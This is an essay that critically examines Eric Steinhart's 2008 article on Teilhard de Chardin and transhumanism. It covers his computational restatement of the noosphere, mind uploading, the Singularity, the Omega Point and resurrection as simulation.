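# Eric Steinhart's "Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism" (2008)

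## What is the article, and why did it ask transhumanists to read a Jesuit?

*Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism* is a 22-page article by Eric Steinhart, a philosopher at William Paterson University in New Jersey, published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in December 2008. The article is about the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) and how his religious theory of evolution relates to transhumanism. Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to enhance human capacities, and that present humans may be in transition to posthuman forms. Steinhart argues that Teilhard was one of the first to express transhumanist ideas. He restates Teilhard's theory in terms of computers and programs, and he urges transhumanists to study it, partly because he expects them to need Christian friends.

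### Teilhard's theory of evolution

Teilhard entered the Jesuit order in 1899, became a priest in 1911 and earned a doctorate in science in Paris in 1922. The Church made him give up his lectureship at the Catholic Institute there, and from 1926 he spent most of two decades in China, where he studied the country's geology and worked on the excavation that uncovered the Peking Man fossils. He wrote his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, in the 1930s, but it was published only in 1955, after his death. *The Divine Milieu* followed in 1957 and the essays of *The Future of Man* in 1959. In 1962 the Holy Office, the Vatican body responsible for doctrine, warned Catholic bishops and teachers that his works contained ambiguities and serious errors.

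Teilhard believed that evolution has a direction, and he measured it by complexity. A thing is complex if it has many varied parts with many varied links between them, whatever its size. Grumett (2007) explains in *Teilhard de Chardin's Evolutionary Natural Theology* that Teilhard thought the largest objects in the universe hardly progress beyond simple atoms, while matter on small planets can go on to form living things. According to his law of complexity-consciousness, more richly organised matter goes with more developed consciousness. He drew the law from the history of life on Earth, in which more elaborate bodies and brains accompany greater mental powers. He then extended it to the simplest matter, claiming that even a particle has some rudiment of mind, too faint for anyone to detect, a view philosophers call panpsychism.

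In Teilhard's account, human beings begin a new stage of evolution. Their thought, trade and communications gradually join to form a layer of collective thought around the Earth, much as living things had earlier formed a biosphere. Teilhard called this layer the noosphere, from the Greek word for mind, and counted radio, television and early electronic computers among its instruments.

Teilhard also thought that the whole process converges on the Omega Point, a final unity in which all persons come together without losing their distinctness. He identified Omega with God in Christ. Grumett stresses that humanity does not reach Omega by its own effort alone, since Christ gathers up and completes what human beings leave unfinished. Teilhard did not claim to have found Omega through science, and he admitted that he would probably never have dared to form the hypothesis if his faith had not already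 supplied it.

### The journal and its readers

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the journal in 1998 as *The Journal of Transhumanism*. The World Transhumanist Association published it until 2004, when the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies took over, according to the *Journal History* of the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies, as the journal was later renamed. It was peer-reviewed and has historically accepted roughly a fifth of submissions. The official history dates the title *Journal of Evolution and Technology* to the 2004 handover, but Mark Walker (2001) had already confirmed the change in a July 2001 email headed *Re: Journal of Evolution and Technology*, and attributed it to public relations.

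Russell Blackford (2008) announced Steinhart's article on 19 December 2008 in *Celebrating our past, imagining our future*. Blackford had become editor that January, and he invited work on the human or posthuman future from almost any discipline, including theology. He also mentioned that he had spent the year clearing a backlog, which may explain why the article twice gives the present as 2006 and cites nothing newer than 2005. It is probably best read as a contribution to the arguments of 2005 and 2006.

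Those arguments suited the same journal, which had devoted an issue to religion in 2005. In *Religion and Transhumanism*, the guest editors, Campbell and Walker (2005), traced the issue to a 2003 meeting between Bostrom and a group attending an Oxford summer seminar on Christianity and the sciences. A workshop in Oxford and a conference in Toronto followed in 2004. Towards the end of the Toronto conference, several transhumanists began to discuss how to manipulate religious people out of their ignorance and so recruit them. Campbell and Walker called this the low point of the event and complained that similar talk was common on transhumanist email lists.

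The seven papers in the issue were more courteous, though their conclusions differed. Hopkins (2005), in *Transcending the Animal*, argued that religion and transhumanism both start from dissatisfaction with the picture of human beings as mere animals. The sociologist William Bainbridge predicted a clash, arguing that technology able to relieve suffering threatens the churches' power. Garner (2005), in *Transhumanism and Christian Social Concern*, found common ground on poverty and physical suffering but "potentially insurmountable differences" over what a human being is, what salvation is and how history ends. He was particularly uneasy about mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer, because Christians value the embodied person and the physical community. The guest editors regretted that the contributors had written almost entirely about Christianity. They listed *The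 Phenomenon of Man* in their bibliography but did not discuss Teilhard in their essay.

Steinhart's recommendation to read a Jesuit needed some defense because most of his readers were not believers. Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*, reports surveys of the World Transhumanist Association from 2004 and 2005, with more than 1,100 respondents. 62% described themselves as secular or atheist and 24% as religious or spiritual; Catholics made up 2%. About 93% expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than from divine intervention, grace or redemption.

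### Five reasons to study Teilhard

Steinhart opens with five reasons for transhumanists to read Teilhard and returns to them at the close. The first is that Teilhard came to transhumanist ideas early. He wrote in favour of genetic and information technologies, expected a worldwide system of computation and communication, and hoped for an egalitarian global society. Steinhart adds that Teilhard was almost certainly the first to discuss technological progress accelerating towards a kind of Singularity, a change so fast and deep that it permanently transforms human life. Teilhard's general sympathy with transhumanism is easier to accept than the claim that he was first, because the article does not survey other early writers. But Grumett describes him as ambivalent about genetic manipulation and convinced that such powers needed moral and religious direction.

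The next reason is Teilhard's influence. Steinhart uses the phrase "Omega Point Theory" for any theory on which the universe evolves towards a godlike final state. John Barrow and Frank Tipler reworked Teilhard's version as physical cosmology in 1986, and transhumanist writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec took up some of their ideas. The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds a weaker version, in which evolution moves towards our conception of God but never reaches it. Yet Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, mentions Teilhard only once and in passing, by Steinhart's count. The influence is clearest in Tipler, who kept Teilhard's term. Steinhart offers only a resemblance between Kurzweil's views and Teilhard's. He also claims that many transhumanists work within Teilhard's framework without knowing it. This is hard to test, because a writer who never cites Teilhard may have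 absorbed his ideas second-hand or reached similar ones independently.

Steinhart also wants transhumanists to read Teilhard for his Christianity. Teilhard held that Christ is at work in evolution and technology, and Steinhart takes this to show that a Christian transhumanism is possible. He grants that many transhumanists dislike the superstitious side of Christian doctrine and the authoritarian side of Christian institutions, but assures them that Teilhard wanted to abandon both. In Grumett's account, however, Teilhard's quarrel with Rome did not make him a sceptic about the central doctrines. He complained about the Church's narrow view of Christ, but he sided with Pope Pius X against the "modernist" scholars whom the pope accused of reducing Christ to a mere man.

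The remaining two reasons are political: defence against conservative Christians and alliance with liberal ones. Steinhart wrote at a time when conservative Christians in the United States were opposing embryonic stem cell research and cloning, and he feared that they would go on to oppose every technique of enhancement. He credited them with the "political power to effectively shut transhumanism down in the West". As opponents he named four writers:

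- Benjamin Wiker, who had written on transhumanism in the *National Catholic Register* in 2003;
- C. Christopher Hook, in *Christianity Today*, in 2004;
- B. Daly, in the Catholic weekly *America* in 2004;
- David Bentley Hart, an Eastern Orthodox theologian, in *The New Atlantis*, in 2005.

Hook, whom Hughes quotes, objected that the basic human problems come from the corruption of the heart, so technology cannot cure them and sin will corrupt the technology too. More evidence about safety or fair access would not answer that objection. Hart was also hostile, but on one point he was closer to the transhumanists. Campbell and Walker quote him as finding "nothing inherently wicked in the desire to become a god", since Christian tradition teaches that human beings may come to share in the divine nature through Christ.

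The threat may have been less serious than Steinhart believed. There was certainly organised opposition, and Hughes records that most leaders of the American religious right endorsed a manifesto in 2003 against cloning, reproductive technologies and human enhancement. But Steinhart's examples are campaigns against particular lines of research, and he concludes without further argument that because conservative Christianity is strong in the United States, it has power over the whole West. Ordinary believers were also less united than their leaders. Hughes reports a pilot survey of 430 people by Bainbridge, in which between 10% and 20% of firm believers in God supported scanning and uploading minds, compared with about a third of agnostics and atheists.

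Steinhart suggests liberal Protestants, process theologians and Christians in the tradition of Irenaeus, a second-century bishop, as allies for transhumanists. In the Irenaean view, God placed humanity in the world immature, and the world's dangers are challenges through which people grow up. A transhumanist could describe the ethical use of technology as part of that growth, as Walker had already argued. Teilhard fits this tradition rather well. Grumett notes that he admired Irenaeus for anticipating modern ideas of progress. Steinhart also hoped that contact with liberal Christians would give transhumanists a deeper idea of social justice, because Teilhard thought the kingdom of heaven was open to everyone, not just an elite. He cites Garner's paper in support, though Garner had been much more doubtful about how far the two sides could go together. Steinhart admits there is a risk that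 some transhumanists might come to rely on faith and neglect practical work.

Teilhard seems more useful to transhumanists for making alliances than for defence. A conservative Catholic who knows of the 1962 warning has little reason to accept him as an authority. Steinhart acknowledges that conservative Catholics attacked Teilhard, but notes that Teilhard still won a large following inside and outside the Church. Transhumanists could learn from his example how to survive such attacks, and perhaps how to speak to undecided Christians.

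### A "computational model" of Teilhard

Steinhart thinks much of Teilhard's language was already old when Teilhard used it, and computer science did not exist when he formed his theory. Steinhart therefore sets out to present the ideas "in a charitable way using a contemporary conceptual vocabulary". In philosophy, reading a text charitably means giving it the most reasonable interpretation it allows. Because the new vocabulary comes largely from computing, he calls the result a computational model of Teilhard's thought. He says it might also be called a transhumanist reading of Teilhard or, more ambitiously, "even a Teilhardian transhumanism".

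Steinhart changes Teilhard's ideas in several ways. He sharpens some definitions, for example by redefining an object's complexity as the amount of computation needed to simulate it. He says flatly that Teilhard was wrong to attribute consciousness to polymers and cells, and he replaces it with computation, so the law of complexity-consciousness becomes a law about increasingly powerful computers. He also arranges Teilhard's history of the universe under six epochs taken from Kurzweil. He is open about this, but some of the resemblance between Teilhard and Kurzweil comes from that arrangement.

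A restatement of this kind must be judged both on whether Teilhard would have recognised the view as his, or at least as a fair development of it, and on whether the view is coherent and likely to be true. Improving it in one respect can weaken it in the other. For example, it is much easier to defend the claim that a cell processes information than the claim that it has an inner life, but Teilhard's law was about the inner life. The credit for a sound computational version may therefore belong to Steinhart, and Teilhard's own theory may still have to be judged on other grounds if that version fails.

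Steinhart's five reasons for reading Teilhard have to be judged in different ways. A transhumanist who wants a usable theory of the future can take whatever works in Teilhard and ignore the rest. But the claims about priority and influence depend on what Teilhard wrote, and so does the hope of winning Christian allies, who would want to find something of their own faith in the result. In a footnote on the pleroma, Teilhard's name for the completed unity of all persons in Christ, Steinhart says he is "not presently concerned with Teilhard's theology". Grumett, writing independently a year earlier, held that Teilhard's scientific interpretation of evolution cannot be separated from the Christian ideas that inspired it.

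## How does the article find mind uploading and superintelligence in Teilhard?

Steinhart arrives at mind uploading and superintelligence in three steps. He redefines complexity, replaces consciousness with computation, and then supplies a technology for the planetary mind that Teilhard expected. None of the passages he quotes from Teilhard describes copying a person's mind onto a computer.

### Complexity as logical depth

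To make his computational definition of complexity precise, Steinhart turns to logical depth, a measure devised by Charles Bennett of IBM. Bennett wanted a quantity that increases when matter organises itself. The length of the shortest program that produces an object will not do, because it is greatest for a string of coin tosses, which has no organisation at all. Bennett looks instead at how long such a program must run. A deep object contains evidence of a long computation, or of a physical process that a computer could simulate only slowly. The examples that Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, discusses come down to three kinds of string:

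- A million zeros are shallow, because a one-line program prints them quickly.
- A million coin tosses are also shallow. No program much shorter than the string can produce it, but a program that simply contains the string and copies it out is fast.
- The second million digits of pi may be deep. They look random, yet a short program can compute pi, throw away the first million digits and print the next million. Nobody knows a short program that does this quickly, though Bennett notes that the depth of the string is unproven.

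The exact definition uses a universal computer, one that can run any program, running a program typed at random. Let P(x) be the probability that the computer prints x and halts, and Pₜ(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. The object x is "t deep with b bits confidence" if Pₜ(x)/P(x) is less than 2⁻ᵇ. With b = 20, the hypothesis that x arose within t steps is less likely than getting tails on twenty coin tosses in a row, which is about one chance in a million.

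Depth fits Teilhard's theory in that deep things, like his complex things, need a long history. This follows from the "slow growth law" that Bennett proved, under which a fast process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. Steinhart goes further and says that on Bennett's view we should expect more complex objects to appear later in any evolutionary process. But the law only limits how fast depth can grow, and doesn't imply that it will. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, gives the sun as an example of a system that is far from equilibrium but seems to keep few details of its past. He also describes a simple simulated system whose depth rises at first and eventually falls, as the evidence of its history decays.

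Depth also depends less on the number of parts than Teilhard's idea of complexity does. Bennett points out that the first bacterium in a sterile bottle makes the contents far more complex, while the many descendants that soon fill it add very little. For Teilhard, joining all of humanity into one network is an enormous rise in complexity. Depth might increase somewhat too, since people are not copies of one another, but extra people and links would add little by themselves.

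### Consciousness as computation

Steinhart next turns to the law of complexity-computation, under which more complex systems emerge together with more powerful computers. He counts computer X as more powerful than computer Y if X can simulate Y but Y cannot simulate X.

Steinhart's definition of power by simulation works for simple machines, because a laptop can simulate a pocket calculator but not the reverse. It fails for idealised universal computers, each of which can simulate all the others if it has enough time and memory. No universal machine is more powerful than any other by this definition, so the ascent stops at universality, just where Teilhard's story becomes interesting. Universality is not rare or special either. Bennett cites work that finds it in a single particle moving inside a suitably complicated box. Steinhart could reply that real machines have limited memory, so a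 small one cannot simulate a large one. Power would then depend mainly on storage, or on speed if there is a deadline. That gives a usable ranking of machines, but it is hard to see it as a ranking of minds.

An object can also have complexity without computing power, or the reverse. Bennett wanted a measure of complexity that would apply to a dead body, a book or a fossil, all of which are complex although they do nothing. He considered computational universality but rejected it because it describes what a system can do, not whether it has done anything. A fossil is deep but computes nothing. Bennett calls an object "ambitious" if it would start a computer on a long but finite calculation, and he points out that such an object may be shallow and even random.

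Steinhart might answer that his law is about the history of the Earth and need not hold for every object. There would be no books without brains, and no fossils without living things. This is a reasonable claim about the past, but it is weaker than Teilhard de Chardin's law, which it replaces. In his essay *The Formation of the Noosphere* (January 1947), Teilhard held that complexity and consciousness are inseparable and rise together, which gave him a reason to extend the pattern into the future. A historical association between deep objects and computers gives much less reason to do so.

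Steinhart's law also omits the inner side of matter, which Teilhard thought indispensable. Teilhard demanded that any interpretation of the universe cover "the interior as well as the exterior of things", a demand Sherman quotes to open a chapter of *An Ever Diverse Pair*. Steinhart keeps Teilhard's vocabulary but changes its meaning. In his account, "involution", or turning inward, begins with molecules that regulate one another in a loop, and "interiority" begins when a cell stores a description of itself in its DNA. But a biologist can extract that DNA and read it, so in Teilhard's terms it still belongs to the exterior.

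The biologist Julian Huxley, who introduced Teilhard de Chardin's *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955) to English readers and shared much of its outlook, was more cautious than Teilhard or Steinhart. He suggested that mental evolution requires a certain complexity, but that complexity may not be its cause. To show that it is the cause, Steinhart would have to argue that the right kind of computation produces experience. This matters for uploading because few people would think they had survived if their program kept running without any experience.

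### The six epochs

With these definitions in place, Steinhart retells the history of the universe in Kurzweil's six epochs.

| Kurzweil's epoch | Teilhard's material | Steinhart's computational version |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and chemistry | Stars build up the elements; every particle has a trace of mind | Atoms do not compute, but their combinations make computation possible |
| Biology | Large molecules and cells have a faint consciousness | Networks of molecules store information and act as switches |
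| Brains | Greater mental powers accompany more complex bodies | Nervous systems learn, and software begins to evolve on its own |
| Technology | Machines and media form a nervous system around the Earth | Computers and communications extend human intelligence outside the body |
| Merger of biology and technology | Human minds form a planetary layer of thought | Uploaded minds run on a planetary supercomputer |
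| The universe wakes up | Humanity passes a critical point and leaves the Earth "spiritually" | Minds continue as software without any material hardware |

Steinhart lists the four epochs that Teilhard observed as the emergence of stars, planets, life and intelligence. Unlike Kurzweil's scheme, this list gives planets their own epoch and has none for technology. The comparison with Kurzweil depends on a boundary between technology and its merger with biology, and that boundary comes from Kurzweil.

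Uploading depends on a step in the third epoch, when self-conscious organisms can revise their picture of themselves and the world, and a society's knowledge can go on developing while human bodies stay much the same. Steinhart describes this as software separating from hardware. Teilhard had noticed something similar in human beings, where inheritance through schools, libraries, laws and customs overtakes inheritance through genes. But both accounts describe knowledge passing from one carrier to another, and it does not follow that a person can be transferred in the same way.

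### From the "super-Brain" to computronium

*The Formation of the Noosphere* also contains the best evidence for Steinhart's account of the fifth epoch. Teilhard argued that other animals turn their own limbs into tools and so become trapped in one way of life, while humans make tools apart from their bodies and remain adaptable. By the twentieth century every machine depended on other machines, and together they tended to form "a single, vast, organized mechanism". Radio and television already linked people's minds. Electronic computers were speeding up thought and preparing a revolution in research. He saw all these instruments as the manifestation of "a particular kind of super-Brain".

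This is remarkable for 1947, and Steinhart is right to draw attention to it. But Teilhard's super-Brain consists largely of people. Steinhart interprets the network of machines as a super-machine that directs its own evolution. Teilhard does write that the machines accelerate and multiply their own growth, but his next sentence, which Steinhart does not quote, places the inventive core of the whole apparatus in "the thinking center of the Noosphere".

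Steinhart also takes Teilhard's remark that the noosphere is "a stupendous thinking machine" as a picture of the Earth converted into a supercomputer, but in Teilhard's essay the remark concludes a discussion of unemployment. Machines were putting tens of millions of people out of work, and Teilhard wanted humanity to devote the energy this released to research, which he thought was becoming humanity's principal function. From another passage, Steinhart cuts a speculation about telepathy and the phrase "insidious growth", which Teilhard applied to the spread of computers.

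Teilhard expected a kind of superintelligence. He foresaw a "single thinking envelope" around the Earth, in which individual minds would reinforce one another. But he stressed that each unit of this collective brain, unlike a nerve cell, is itself a thinking being, and that no distinct centre of superhuman consciousness had yet appeared. He also expected that biology would soon give people some control over heredity and the development of their brains, so that thought might "artificially perfect the thinking instrument itself". This hope is recognisably transhumanist, though it concerns living brains.

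Steinhart gives his own sketch of "a technically plausible way" for the planetary mind to emerge. It starts with devices that connect brains to computers, some of which existed when he wrote. He takes from Moravec the proposal that a scanner could read a human brain and body and extract the program they run, which Steinhart calls the body-program. A supercomputer could then run the program in place of the body.

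Steinhart sees two defects in the Internet, that it consists of separate machines with thin links between them and that it needs outside power. He would replace it with a continuous layer of computronium, matter organised for computing, covering all the planet's land. The layer would consist of tiny silicon or carbon robots that build and repair themselves and run on sunlight. In time, scanners would upload every living thing, and people, animals and plants would live on in a simulation of "their past ecosystems".

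The word "past" suggests that the original forests and grasslands are gone, and a solar-powered layer over all the land would leave little room for them. Steinhart compares the layer to the "grey goo" that worried the computer scientist Bill Joy, a runaway mass of self-copying robots, but says his version does not destroy life. He does not explain what happens to the original organisms after scanning, or who decides. His confidence makes sense if a living thing is the program its body runs, but anyone who thinks an animal is a body will probably see the plan as replacing the biosphere with a record of it.

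Treating this layer as Teilhard's noosphere raises a further difficulty. Teilhard warned that when people combine only mechanically, like meshing gear-wheels, their activities tend to cancel out or become mechanical. He thought union enriches each person only when sympathy draws people together, and he hoped that the collective brain would also "find its heart". Computronium would give uploaded minds faster connections and a reliable power supply, but Steinhart doesn't explain in his sketch why they would care for one another.

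### Two singularities

Steinhart applies the word "Singularity" to two events. The first is Kurzweil's Singularity, in which human thought merges with technology, leaving no distinction between human and machine or between physical and virtual reality. Steinhart sees the birth of the noosphere as the counterpart of this merger. But he recognises that the decisive event for Teilhard comes later, at what Teilhard called a critical point, when collective humanity passes into another state. Steinhart names this the Teilhardian Singularity. In one passage he quotes, humanity passes by "translation or dematerialization" to another sphere of the universe. Steinhart takes this to mean that minds will no longer need matter and will run in the pleroma, which he conceives as a deeper physical network.

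Steinhart also says that Teilhard identified the critical point with the parousia, the return of Christ at the end of history. The quotation he gives supports a slightly weaker claim, that the "parousiac spark" can only pass between Heaven and a humanity that has reached a certain collective maturity. On this view, Christ's return requires human maturity but also depends on Heaven. This would matter a good deal to a Christian ally, because it means no technology could bring about the event by itself.

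According to *The Singularity*, an essay on Kurzweil and the Christian idea that humans may become godlike, some estimates put the singularity around 2035, whereas Teilhard thought that humanity might need "several million years" to complete itself. His view of the limits of prediction is closer to that of the novelist and futurist Vernor Vinge, who borrowed the word "singularity" from astrophysics to describe a horizon beyond which nobody can predict. Teilhard wrote that at the summit of human development the law of complexity and consciousness ceases to operate and the compass "runs amok", though he went on to describe an escape from time and space towards a final centre of unity.

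Steinhart's reason for this escape is that matter can perform only so much computation, and an expanding intelligence will eventually reach that limit. Teilhard's reasons in 1947 concerned union and hope, so more computing power would not address them. Once humanity has united, it has nothing left to unite with unless it meets other thinking planets, which he considered extremely unlikely. Humanity also finds the prospect of total extinction intolerable.

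### The claim to be first

Steinhart's claim that Teilhard was almost certainly the first to discuss a Singularity has some support, since Teilhard connected acceleration with a coming threshold. In *The Transformation and Continuation in Man of the Mechanism of Evolution*, Teilhard (1951) compared evolution to an aircraft that gathers speed along a runway, with the first appearance of human thought as the take-off. But he added that social unification had begun to accelerate rapidly within the previous two centuries, and that at a further critical point some justification of life "may well be waiting for us".

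The acceleration in that essay is mostly in contact between people, whose connections multiply "in geometric progression". Steinhart sees "a primitive version of Moore's Law" in a similar phrase from *The Phenomenon of Man*. That phrase has no doubling time, whereas Moore's law gives one for a definite quantity, the number of components on a chip.

Publication dates are the main problem for the claim. *The Phenomenon of Man* was not published until 1955. *The Formation of the Noosphere* was published in 1947, a date Vidal (2021) also gives in *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*. Steinhart's reference list omits four other relevant writers.

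The American historian Henry Adams wrote *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* in 1909, and it was published posthumously in 1919. Adams supposed that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the phase before it. On one set of assumptions, he calculated that thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Some thirty years before Teilhard's book, Adams had described history as accelerating toward an end point, though he did not predict superintelligence.

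In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the British physicist J. D. Bernal imagined brains living on inside machines and joining to form compound minds. He also speculated that humanity might finally dissolve into light. Bernal's brains in machines are closer to uploading than anything Steinhart quotes from Teilhard, and the dissolution into light resembles Teilhard's passage out of matter.

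The remaining two appeared in print later. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and the approach of an "essential singularity" in human history. Ulam did not date the conversation, but it must have taken place before von Neumann died in February 1957. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". Good's mechanism has no real equivalent in Teilhard's 1947 essay, where people do the inventing.

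Teilhard therefore published the idea before Ulam and Good, but Adams and Bernal had each published an important part of it before he wrote his main book. He may still have been the first to combine acceleration, a worldwide network of minds and machines, and a passage to a higher state in a single theory. To show even this, Steinhart would have had to compare him with earlier writers. Techgnosis' *The Omega Network* (2008), published nine months before Steinhart's article, had already made the more modest claim that the Omega Point "clearly foreshadows" the Singularity.

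### Catastrophe

In *The Phenomenon of Man*, Teilhard listed cosmic collisions, microbes, sterility, war and revolution as disasters that could end humanity prematurely. He admitted that all of them were possible in theory but was sure that "they will not happen". In *A Great Event Foreshadowed*, he called the unification of mankind irresistible, partly because the Earth has a closed surface.

Teilhard also argued from motivation. In 1947 he wrote that people cannot keep working for the future unless they believe the best of their work will escape destruction, and that if it all ends in nothing, "we have been cheated". This may be true of human psychology, but it gives no reason to think that anyone will survive a virus or a war.

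In 1951, Teilhard conceded that the rise of mass society had brought "a first wave of slavery, of levelling-down, of ugliness and disaster". He then compared these evils to froth on a wave and directed his readers to the movement beneath it.

Steinhart does not share Teilhard's certainty, which he connects with the Final Anthropic Principle (FAP), the claim that intelligence must arise in the universe and, once it has arisen, will never die out. He finds the principle difficult to defend and says that Teilhard's version is a matter of religious faith. In his view, present trends support at most some probability that humanity will reach the fifth or sixth epoch, though the chance that some civilisation somewhere will do so is perhaps higher. He still says he will proceed "as if Teilhard's version of the FAP is true".

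That is a fair way to explore Teilhard's vision, but Steinhart's account of the fifth epoch has no failed uploads, hostile machines or struggle over who controls the computronium. Other writers on the Singularity were discussing such dangers at the time. According to *The Singularity*, the futurist Damien Broderick conceded that self-copying robots might smother the Earth, and Jaron Lanier, who admired the movement's boldness but found it creepy, called evolution "nothing more than the victor's word for genocide". Steinhart can leave out a conflict between humanity and superintelligence because in his version the superintelligence is humanity, uploaded and joined together. If an independent machine got there first, or only a few people did, Teilhard's faith would not be enough to protect everyone else.

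## How does it turn resurrection and the Omega Point into computing?

Others described the Omega Point as a computer before Steinhart did. He traces the idea from Teilhard to Barrow and Tipler, and from them to Moravec and Kurzweil, but his evidence is weaker for the later links. The link between Teilhard and Tipler is secure, since Tipler acknowledged in 1989 that the name was Teilhard's. For Moravec, Steinhart cites two whole books and quotes no passage that draws on Barrow and Tipler. One of the books, *Mind Children* (1988), already proposed bringing back the dead by running every possible program, an idea that Tipler developed at length in 1994. Tipler may have taken this idea from Moravec, or each may have arrived at it independently. For Kurzweil, Steinhart's only evidence is a resemblance between the ideas.

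Steinhart came to these ideas without Teilhard. In Sudduth's *Conversation with Steinhart on Life after Death*, he recalls growing up in a strict evangelical household and being fascinated by the resurrection of the body. He left Christianity, worked for nearly a decade as a computer scientist, and then read Moravec's *Mind Children*. Its ideas struck him as closely resembling the Bible's.

### A computer at the end of time

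Barrow and Tipler discuss several anthropic principles, which connect the nature of the universe with the existence of observers. Hardly anyone disputes the weak principle, under which any theory of the universe must be consistent with the existence of creatures able to state it. Under the strong principle, the universe must have properties that allow life to develop at some stage. The Final Anthropic Principle (FAP) goes much further, because under it intelligence must emerge and can never die out. The existence of observers today supports the weak principle but gives no reason to expect any in a trillion years.

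Tipler argued that physicists know a beautiful postulate is more likely to be correct than an ugly one, so the FAP, being beautiful, is probably true. Steinhart rightly calls this argument very weak. A beautiful idea with a 10% chance of being true is more likely than an ugly one with a 1% chance, but it is still probably false. In a footnote, Steinhart mentions another argument, which Teilhard sketched but did not develop: spirit can grow without limit, and whatever is possible will be realised. But the extinction of spirit also seems possible, so by the same reasoning it would happen too.

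Barrow and Tipler also proposed a physical mechanism. In their account, life spreads from Earth until it fills half the universe. At about that time, the universe stops expanding and starts collapsing toward a Big Crunch. The collapse keeps supplying energy, life uses it ever more efficiently, and computing power rises without bound. At the final moment, the universe is an infinitely powerful computer running all possible finite computations. These include exact simulations of the dead and their worlds, which Tipler calls emulations. The emulated people need not suffer and die again, because the computer can improve their lives.

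Steinhart rejects this scheme because astronomers have found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which leaves no Big Crunch to power the computer. Tipler still argues that many models of the universe require a final collapse. The observations have become somewhat less settled since Steinhart wrote. A 2025 paper in *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society* argued that the expansion is now slowing and could end in a Big Crunch, and another paper had reached similar conclusions earlier that year. The consensus among cosmologists is still against a collapse. If the new results hold up, Steinhart could no longer say that observation refutes Tipler, but Tipler's theory would still need the universe to collapse, rather than expand ever more slowly, and to contain life able to exploit the energy.

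Steinhart adds that Teilhard would have rejected resurrection on any material machine, because all such machines have limits. This objection is less convincing against Tipler, who claims that the collapse of the universe removes those limits.

### The pleroma as a network

Kurzweil's scheme does not need a Big Crunch. Civilisation would turn the solar system into a computer by building shells around the sun to capture its energy, then spread outwards and convert "dumb" matter into "smart" matter. He conjectures that intelligence will eventually be stronger than the large impersonal forces of the cosmos, so that the fate of the universe is "a decision yet to be made". Teilhard also considered expansion through space. He wrote that humanity might move to Venus and imagined two noospheres meeting across space, but he thought such expansion was a dead end.

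Steinhart therefore sends intelligence into the pleroma, Teilhard's final unity in Christ. Teilhard insists that the pleroma is physical but not material, and Steinhart finds a modern scientific counterpart in the theory that the deepest level of physics is computation. His model is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Patterns called gliders travel across the grid although no cell moves. Steinhart suggests that, in the same way, there may be a computer at every point of space. The states of these computers make up the physical fields, and particles of matter are disturbances travelling through those fields. Human beings are now material patterns of this kind, but the underlying computers could run a person's body-program directly.

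Steinhart says that our descendants may "learn to program the pleroma", but he does not describe how they could begin. In the Game of Life, a glider can change the cells in its path, but it cannot change the rule that every cell obeys. If people are patterns of the same sort, they can reach the deeper level only by rearranging matter, and whatever they write there will still follow the existing rule.

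Steinhart also quotes Teilhard incompletely in the main text, where he says that those who enter the pleroma are "physically incorporated" into it. The fuller quotation, in a footnote, says they are incorporated into the "whole of the consummated Christ". For Teilhard, then, people are joined to a person. In *Trinitizing the Universe*, a study of Teilhard's idea of God, Delio (2018) describes "pleromization" as God filling the universe with divine life, whereas intelligent beings have to find their own way into Steinhart's network.

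### Infinitely many steps in two seconds

Steinhart suggests that each computer in the network might be an accelerating universal Turing machine. An ordinary Turing machine is an idealised computer that works one step at a time and has as much memory as it needs. The accelerating kind does every step in half the time of the step before. If the first step takes one second, the next takes half a second, then a quarter, then an eighth. After n steps the total time is

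1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ seconds.

Ten steps take about 1.998 seconds and twenty take about 1.999998. Any finite number of steps takes less than two seconds, so after two seconds the machine has performed infinitely many.

Such a machine could do things that no ordinary computer can. For example, it could check every even number above 2 and switch on a light if it found one that is not the sum of two primes. If there were no such number, an ordinary computer would search forever and never be able to report that. The accelerating machine would finish in two seconds, and if the light were still off, every even number above 2 would be the sum of two primes.

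The machine has no last step, however, so if its state never settles, its steps don't determine what state it ends in. The philosopher James Thomson raised this problem in 1954 with a lamp that someone switches on and off at ever shorter intervals over two seconds. Nothing that happens before the two seconds end determines whether the lamp is then on or off.

There is also a physical problem. If a machine's first step took one second, its 145th would take less than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, where physicists expect their present theories to fail. Steinhart could reply that the pleroma lies deeper than those theories reach, but then they could not support it either. He was more cautious in two earlier papers, according to *Philosophical Writing*, a page of his own abstracts. The first, from 1998, examined reasons for thinking the universe is computationally finite at its foundation.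 The second, from 2007, recommended studying infinite machines whether or not our universe contains any.

### Will everyone live again?

To explain how the dead could join this network, Steinhart follows a tradition from Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas in which the soul is the form of the body. He takes that form to be the body-program, which covers the computation in every cell as well as the mind. Resurrection happens when machines in the pleroma begin to run this program, and Steinhart identifies the result with St Paul's "spiritual body". Such a body might later develop into something like Moravec's "bush robots", whose limbs divide into ever finer limbs.

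But humanity could die out before it reaches the pleroma, and those already dead have missed the chance in any case. Steinhart therefore offers an argument that everyone will be resurrected whatever happens to the Earth:

1. Some civilisation in our universe will probably become "cosmic", meaning that it enters the pleroma.
2. A cosmic civilisation will be able to simulate every civilisation of lesser intelligence.
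3. Ethics and its own desire for omniscience oblige it to do so.
4. It will be sensitive to these obligations.
5. It will therefore simulate all less complex civilisations and guide them to the cosmic level.
6. If human civilisation is less complex, it will be one of them.

The argument no longer depends on the FAP, since one successful civilisation anywhere would be enough. But its starting point is only probable, and Steinhart doesn't estimate how probable. The chance that some civilisation succeeds is higher than the chance that humanity does, but it could still be low.

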